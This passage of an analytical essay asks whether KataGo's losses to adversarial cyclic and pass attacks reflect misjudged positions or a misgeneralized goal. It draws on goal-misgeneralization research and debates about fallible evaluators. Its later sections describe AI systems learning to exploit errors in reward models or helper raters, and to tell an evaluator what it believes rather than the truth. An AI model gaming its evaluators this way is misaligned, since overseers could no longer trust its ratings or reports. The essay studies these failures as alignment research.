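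The main obstacle is the computation needed to find attacks, which in the nine rounds was 18 times the amount used to learn to defend against them. A population would need many such attackers, and they would add little if they all discovered the same kind of ring. To encourage variety, Balduzzi and colleagues use a form of PSRO that steers strategies into different niches. It consistently beat existing methods in two highly non-transitive resource allocation games. However, their aim was a stronger set of agents, which can cover its members' weaknesses by mixing strategies. A single reliable Go engine would need one network that has learned from all the agents.

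Another option is to change the learning rule so that play settles near an equilibrium. DeepMind's DeepNash does this through self-play in Stratego, a board game that hides the identity of the opponent's pieces. Stratego's game tree is 10^175 times larger than that of Go, so size alone does not rule the method out. Such a rule should help if KataGo fails because its self-play cycles among strategies instead of settling. But if KataGo fails because endangered rings almost never appear in its training games, applying the rule to the same kind of games would probably leave the error in place.

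To test the effect of self-play itself, researchers could train three engines with the same network design and total computation. One would learn by ordinary self-play, one by playing against a varied population, and one by self-play from a wide range of unusual starting positions. Researchers would then train new adversaries against each engine, with equal budgets and several different starting points. If only the population-trained engine resisted the adversaries, the choice of opponent would be the likely cause. If the engine trained from varied positions did equally well, the positions missing from ordinary self-play would matter more than who had played them. If all three engines lost rings at similar rates, the explanation would have to include how networks of this kind generalize, whatever games they learn from.

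## Whether the losses show a wrong goal

Retraining and new network designs are both attempts to prevent KataGo's losses by improving its judgment. Some people who saw the early-passing games thought the engine had judged the positions correctly but was playing for a different result from the one the match rules rewarded. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, have defined this kind of failure and produced it in simpler games.

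### Goal and capability misgeneralization

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways a trained agent can fail in unfamiliar conditions. It can stop doing anything sensible, which is a capability failure, or it can keep its skills but use them for the wrong goal, which is goal misgeneralization.

Their main example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent was rewarded only for reaching it. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. It could still handle the enemies and obstacles, so its skills had carried over. Dying or getting stuck on the way would have been a capability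 failure.

The reward was correct throughout training, but the goals "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behaviour in every training level, so nothing favoured the intended goal. Moving the coin in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

Success rates alone can hide this failure, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on correcting the failure, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 per cent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

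To define goal misgeneralization formally, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's recorded behaviour τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

R ranges over possible goals, d ranges over fixed policies that need not serve any goal, and η is the plausibility of each before the behaviour is observed. An agent has a misgeneralized goal if it earns little of the intended reward and p_agent is on average larger than p_device. In a small grid maze, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the target's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for an agent that got stuck when its starting point moved.

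Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. They provisionally count a system as capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well would be quick compared with training it from scratch. The system's behaviour must also fit some other goal, although the system need not represent that goal internally.

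"Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough for Correct Goals" illustrates the difference between a capability failure and a wrong goal with an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to follow an expert partner. When its view was flipped upside down, the agent got stuck, which was a capability failure. When the expert was replaced with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and kept collecting penalties. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to notice the problem.

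Later work has made the definition stricter and the evidence easier to check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) requires that the agent play optimally for the intended objective in training, then play optimally for some other objective in the new conditions while doing very badly by the intended one. It also models an agent's beliefs separately from its objective, so a bad action can come from either. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) adds a practical check by measuring how well an agent scores on the suspected wrong goal and whether it still performs well in levels where the two goals agree. Low scores on the intended goal are evidence of a wrong goal only if the agent is still competent at something else.

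### What else could KataGo be playing for?

Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization might well include the losses to the cyclic attack, because KataGo's moves in these games look purposeful. They wall off territory and build a large lead. However, Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that systems with several agents don't fit naturally into their framework, and a two-player game is such a system.

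It is much harder to name the goal KataGo would be pursuing instead of winning. Shah and colleagues looked for examples in which the system achieves a near-optimal score on some non-trivial task. By the end of a lost ring fight, KataGo is behind on territory and stones, under both human and computer scoring. It can't be playing to keep the ring, since it passes up simple moves that would save the ring. Playing for whatever its search rates highest would describe the games it wins equally well, so that goal doesn't set the losses apart.

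A mistaken evaluation of the position explains the same moves more easily than a wrong goal does. KataGo predicts a win until shortly before the capture. Defending the ring would waste a move if the ring were safe, so an engine that plays to win but misjudges the ring as safe would be expected to leave it undefended.

Whether KataGo meets the capability condition depends on how broadly the task is described. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, a network needed less than 0.1% of its original training computation to learn to beat the first cyclic adversary in most games. By the test of quick tuning, KataGo was therefore already capable of beating that adversary. It was much further from being able to judge rings in general. After nine rounds of such training, it still lost to new attacks whose rings had different inner shapes, though the paper says these differences have little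 effect on optimal play. Even if the task is described only as beating the first adversary, there would still be no identifiable wrong goal behind the losses.

### Early passing as the best case for a wrong goal

Early passing fits the definition much better. KataGo had the skill to win these games, because it won them all once the researchers forbade it to pass early. The ban did not make it stronger overall. Wang and colleagues found that the restricted version won 456 of 1,000 games against the ordinary one without search, and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits each. The obvious candidate for the other goal is to finish the game once it is won by human standards, which KataGo almost always does in the games it loses to the pass attack. Judged on behaviour alone, the case for a wrong goal is about as strong here as it is for the CoinRun agent.

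In the LessWrong discussion of the first paper by Wang and colleagues, ChristianKl argued that the behaviour was a success. He said KataGo's developers had made the effort to adapt computer rules to what human players want, and that an engine that won the published games would have been easier to build. He thought alignment often involves choosing between a measure that is easy for computers to score and what people care about, and that the developers had chosen correctly.

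Shah and colleagues distinguish between what the designers want, the objective they train the system on, and the objective that best describes its behaviour. If ChristianKl is right, KataGo's behaviour departs from its training objective but comes closer to what its designers want. In CoinRun, by contrast, the training objective matches what the designers want, and only the behaviour departs from both.

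Another commenter replied that KataGo had missed a rare danger, and compared it to a tired driver on a road full of realistic models of children. The driver soon learns to treat every figure as a model. If one in a thousand is a real child, the driver will eventually hit a child without wanting to. A more alert driver would look for signs of life and stop. KataGo without search is like the tired driver because it has learned that scattered dead stones in its territory are almost always harmless.

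The same commenter still liked part of ChristianKl's argument, and thought that KataGo had ended up suiting people, though this made it slightly easier to exploit. These views are compatible because a habit can suit users even if nothing in training taught the network to please them.

KataGo's training gives little reason to think it learned such a goal. The network learned from games against itself, with no human opponents to please. The scoring code removes some hopeless stones, and KataGo slightly favors passing when it would not change the score, but neither feature rewards a pass that loses the game. The positions in which networks pass too early also vary from one network to another, though a general preference for ending settled games should apply to all such positions. The network also predicts a win under the match rules, while a player who passed out of courtesy would predict a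 loss.

### Search as a test of the goal

Search provides more direct evidence, because KataGo stops passing once a little search reaches the exact final score. If KataGo preferred to end games that are settled by human standards, finding out that a pass loses under computer rules should not stop it from passing.

This is good evidence about the engine as a whole, whose goal is to win under the rules. It is weaker evidence about the network, because the search replaces the network's estimate with the code's result. Even a network that had learned to please human users would stop passing as part of this engine. The false forecast is better evidence about the network.

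Systems with a wrong goal can also get worse as they plan better. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a planner that has learned both how its actions change the world and how much reward the results deserve. A more accurate model of the world should make the planner more competent, but if its learned idea of reward is biased, it will become more competent at pursuing the wrong thing. KataGo generally shows the opposite pattern, since more search makes it less likely to lose to either attack, although for some ring positions even a billion visits aren't enough.

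The available cases differ in what information about the intended goal reaches the system, and in whether its behaviour changes as a result:

| Case | Information available during the test | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent | It can see the coin, but has no input that reports reward | Usually runs past the coin |
| Agent that follows a partner | It receives its own penalties as an input | Keeps following the partner |
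| KataGo, pass attack | Search reaches the exact final score | Stops passing |
| KataGo, cyclic attack | Search sometimes gets close enough to the capture | Often finds the saving move |

The partner-following agent gives the clearest evidence of a wrong goal, because it keeps following its partner despite having the relevant information. KataGo, by contrast, changes its move when its search finds that the move loses. The CoinRun agent is an intermediate case. It never gets a comparable chance to learn that the end of the level is worthless, so one could also say that it falsely believes the reward is there.

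### The ambiguity of "world model"

The example of a learned planner suggests an argument for goal failure. If a planner has a perfect model of its world and still plays badly, its goal would seem to be at fault. KataGo has a perfect model of how moves change the board, because the game code supplies it, yet it loses to some weak opponents.

The argument fails because "world model" can mean either the rules by which one position leads to the next or everything the engine represents as true, including who will win. KataGo's code supplies the rules in full, but the value head usually has to estimate who will win, and this estimate fails in the ring fights.

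A person can likewise know all the axioms of geometry and be wrong about a theorem. The rules of Go determine whether a ring can escape, so an engine with unlimited search would never misjudge one. KataGo has failed to work out a consequence of rules that its code already contains. One commenter on the passing games similarly said that KataGo had been programmed to be aware of the danger, which is different from its network having learned about it.

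This gap also limits how well the newer formal definitions apply to Go. Friedl and colleagues assume that every agent uses its model of the world optimally. Under this assumption, an agent with KataGo's model of the rules would play perfect Go, so any loss from a winning position would have to come from its goal. Real engines have limited computation, so an engine can have a correct model of the rules and the goal of winning, and still evaluate a position incorrectly.

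The rules don't specify how the opponent will play either, so KataGo's assumption that its opponent rates moves as it does is another false belief that contributes to the losses.

### Is the value head a belief or a stand-in for the goal?

So far, the value head's output has counted as a belief about who will win, which fits its training to predict results.

But the value head also guides KataGo's choice of moves, much as a goal would. The search prefers moves that lead to high values, and in most positions it can't reach the end of the game to check them. Someone who saw only that part of the program might reasonably say that KataGo's aim was to reach positions to which its value head assigns high values.

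Langosco and colleagues treat a similar component of the CoinRun agent in this second way. The agent has a critic, which estimates future reward, and an actor, which chooses the moves and learns from the critic's estimates. The critic gave high values near the end of a level, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was still highest just before the wall, but the actor went through it in all 114 cases. They concluded that the two had learned different substitutes for the coin, with the critic valuing the wall and the actor moving right.

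This result is a reason for caution about inferring an engine's goal from its forecasts. When KataGo plays without search, its moves come from the policy head, so the value head's forecast of a win does not cause the pass. The policy head could in principle have learned to pass for some other reason. But KataGo's two heads are more closely tied than the CoinRun agent's actor and critic, because the policy head learns to predict the output of a search that the value head guides. Their outputs are also consistent in the passing games, where the value head forecasts a win and the policy head passes as if the game were won.

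There may be no deeper fact about which description is correct. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that observers usually infer an agent's beliefs from its actions and goals, or its goals from its actions and beliefs. With AI systems, both are often uncertain, and several combinations of beliefs and goals can predict the same behaviour. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the division into goals and capabilities a sensible abstraction for describing behaviour. It also finds that one repair can reduce both kinds of failure. An agent that judges more accurately which targets it can reach will pursue fewer bad targets, and this judgment is itself a capability.

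Whether the value head is treated as a belief or as a stand-in for the goal still affects what to expect from KataGo. If it is a belief, better information from search or more training games should be enough to correct the play. If it is a stand-in for the goal, KataGo will steer towards positions the value head rates highly whenever search can't reach the real result, and an opponent can exploit the difference between the two. Both descriptions fit the long ring fights. "Belief" is the better word for the engine as a whole, because an exact result always overrides the value head's estimate, and a wrong goal would not be overridden so readily.

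A subtler version of the goal reading relies on the value head being trained on self-play games. Strictly, the value head learns the chance that one copy of KataGo would beat another. Its estimate could therefore be right for self-play and wrong against the adversary, if a copy in the adversary's place would also miss the capture. KataGo's goal would then be "beat a copy of yourself", which, like "go right", agreed with the intended goal throughout training.

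Self-play results can differ from the results of perfect play. In the position with disconnected columns that Wang and colleagues built, Black can force a win, but KataGo playing Black loses 40 per cent of games against itself. A value head that had learned perfectly from those games would put Black's chances at 60 per cent. But this is unlikely to be the main problem with rings. Self-play games that started from ring positions quickly improved KataGo's forecasts, so its copies must have been capturing enough rings for the value head to learn the danger. One could check this directly by having two copies of the original network finish games from positions in which the ring is already lost.

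### When a fallible evaluator trains another system

If the value head were used to train another system, its errors could also affect what that system learned. Something similar can already happen inside KataGo. If the value head overrates rings, the policy head can learn through the search to leave them undefended.

A more independent learner would be a new Go program that earned its reward from KataGo's forecast at move 150 instead of the final result. The program would be rewarded for large rings even when they were about to die. It might then learn to build doomed rings on purpose because its training rewarded them, which would turn KataGo's evaluation error into the new program's goal.

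*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) would class this as goal misspecification, in which the training objective fails to capture what the designers want. In goal misgeneralization, the system learns a wrong goal even though the objective may be correct. A fallible evaluator can cause either problem, depending on whether its mistakes show up during training.

Friedl and colleagues prove a result for each case. They consider an AI system that answers questions and an evaluator that rewards the answers it thinks are true. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, any system that is optimal for this reward will learn to say what the evaluator believes. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make them elsewhere, the system may still learn to say what the evaluator believes. For example, an engineer might correctly label every piece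 of code in a training set but miss subtle faults in harder code. A system trained on those labels could learn to report either whether code is correct or whether the engineer would think it is, and both policies would earn the maximum reward in training.

The second result shows only that the bad outcome is possible, and it gives no probability for either outcome. It applies to training methods that do not favour any system over others that perform equally well. Real training methods do favour some solutions, which might make the bad outcome more or less likely.

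Adam Gleave, who managed the project that attacked KataGo, argues in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that the risk is serious. Most plans for aligning a powerful AI system rely on helper systems, for instance to rate its actions. If the helpers have exploitable errors, the main system can earn better ratings by exploiting those errors than by doing its task. Many researchers had expected such errors to disappear as systems became more capable, but KataGo is evidence that they can persist in a system far above human level.

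The Go experiments support only part of this argument. They show that a very strong evaluator can make large errors and that an opponent can find them. But the adversary earned its reward by winning games, not by getting high ratings from KataGo's value head, which gave it almost no chance of winning for most of each game. The experiments therefore don't show how readily a system trained on an evaluator's ratings would learn to exploit the evaluator's errors.

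Another alignment researcher replied to Gleave that the problem mainly increases the amount of training data needed. When developers train a chatbot from human feedback, they usually train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict people's ratings. The chatbot may learn to exploit an error in the reward model, but people then rate the new outputs, and the next version of the reward model corrects the error. The reward model therefore only has to be accurate on the outputs the current chatbot tends to produce. Developers can also penalize the chatbot for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

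Gleave largely accepts this for ordinary training from human feedback. He thinks that at worst the system would keep moving from one exploit to another, which would make it useless but probably not very dangerous. He worries more that the amount of feedback needed might rise exponentially with the difficulty of the task. He also doubts that the remedy would work for tasks too complex for people to judge, because they could not reliably tell when the system was exploiting the helper.

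The results of repeatedly retraining KataGo give each side some support. Correcting it after each new attack took far less computation than finding the attack, as the reply about data requirements would predict. Yet after nine rounds a new adversary could still beat it, so the corrections had not made its evaluation reliable. Correction is also unusually easy in Go, because the game code scores every finished game exactly and with very little computation. Developers would need helpers most for tasks that people can't check, where they would have no comparable source of correct answers.
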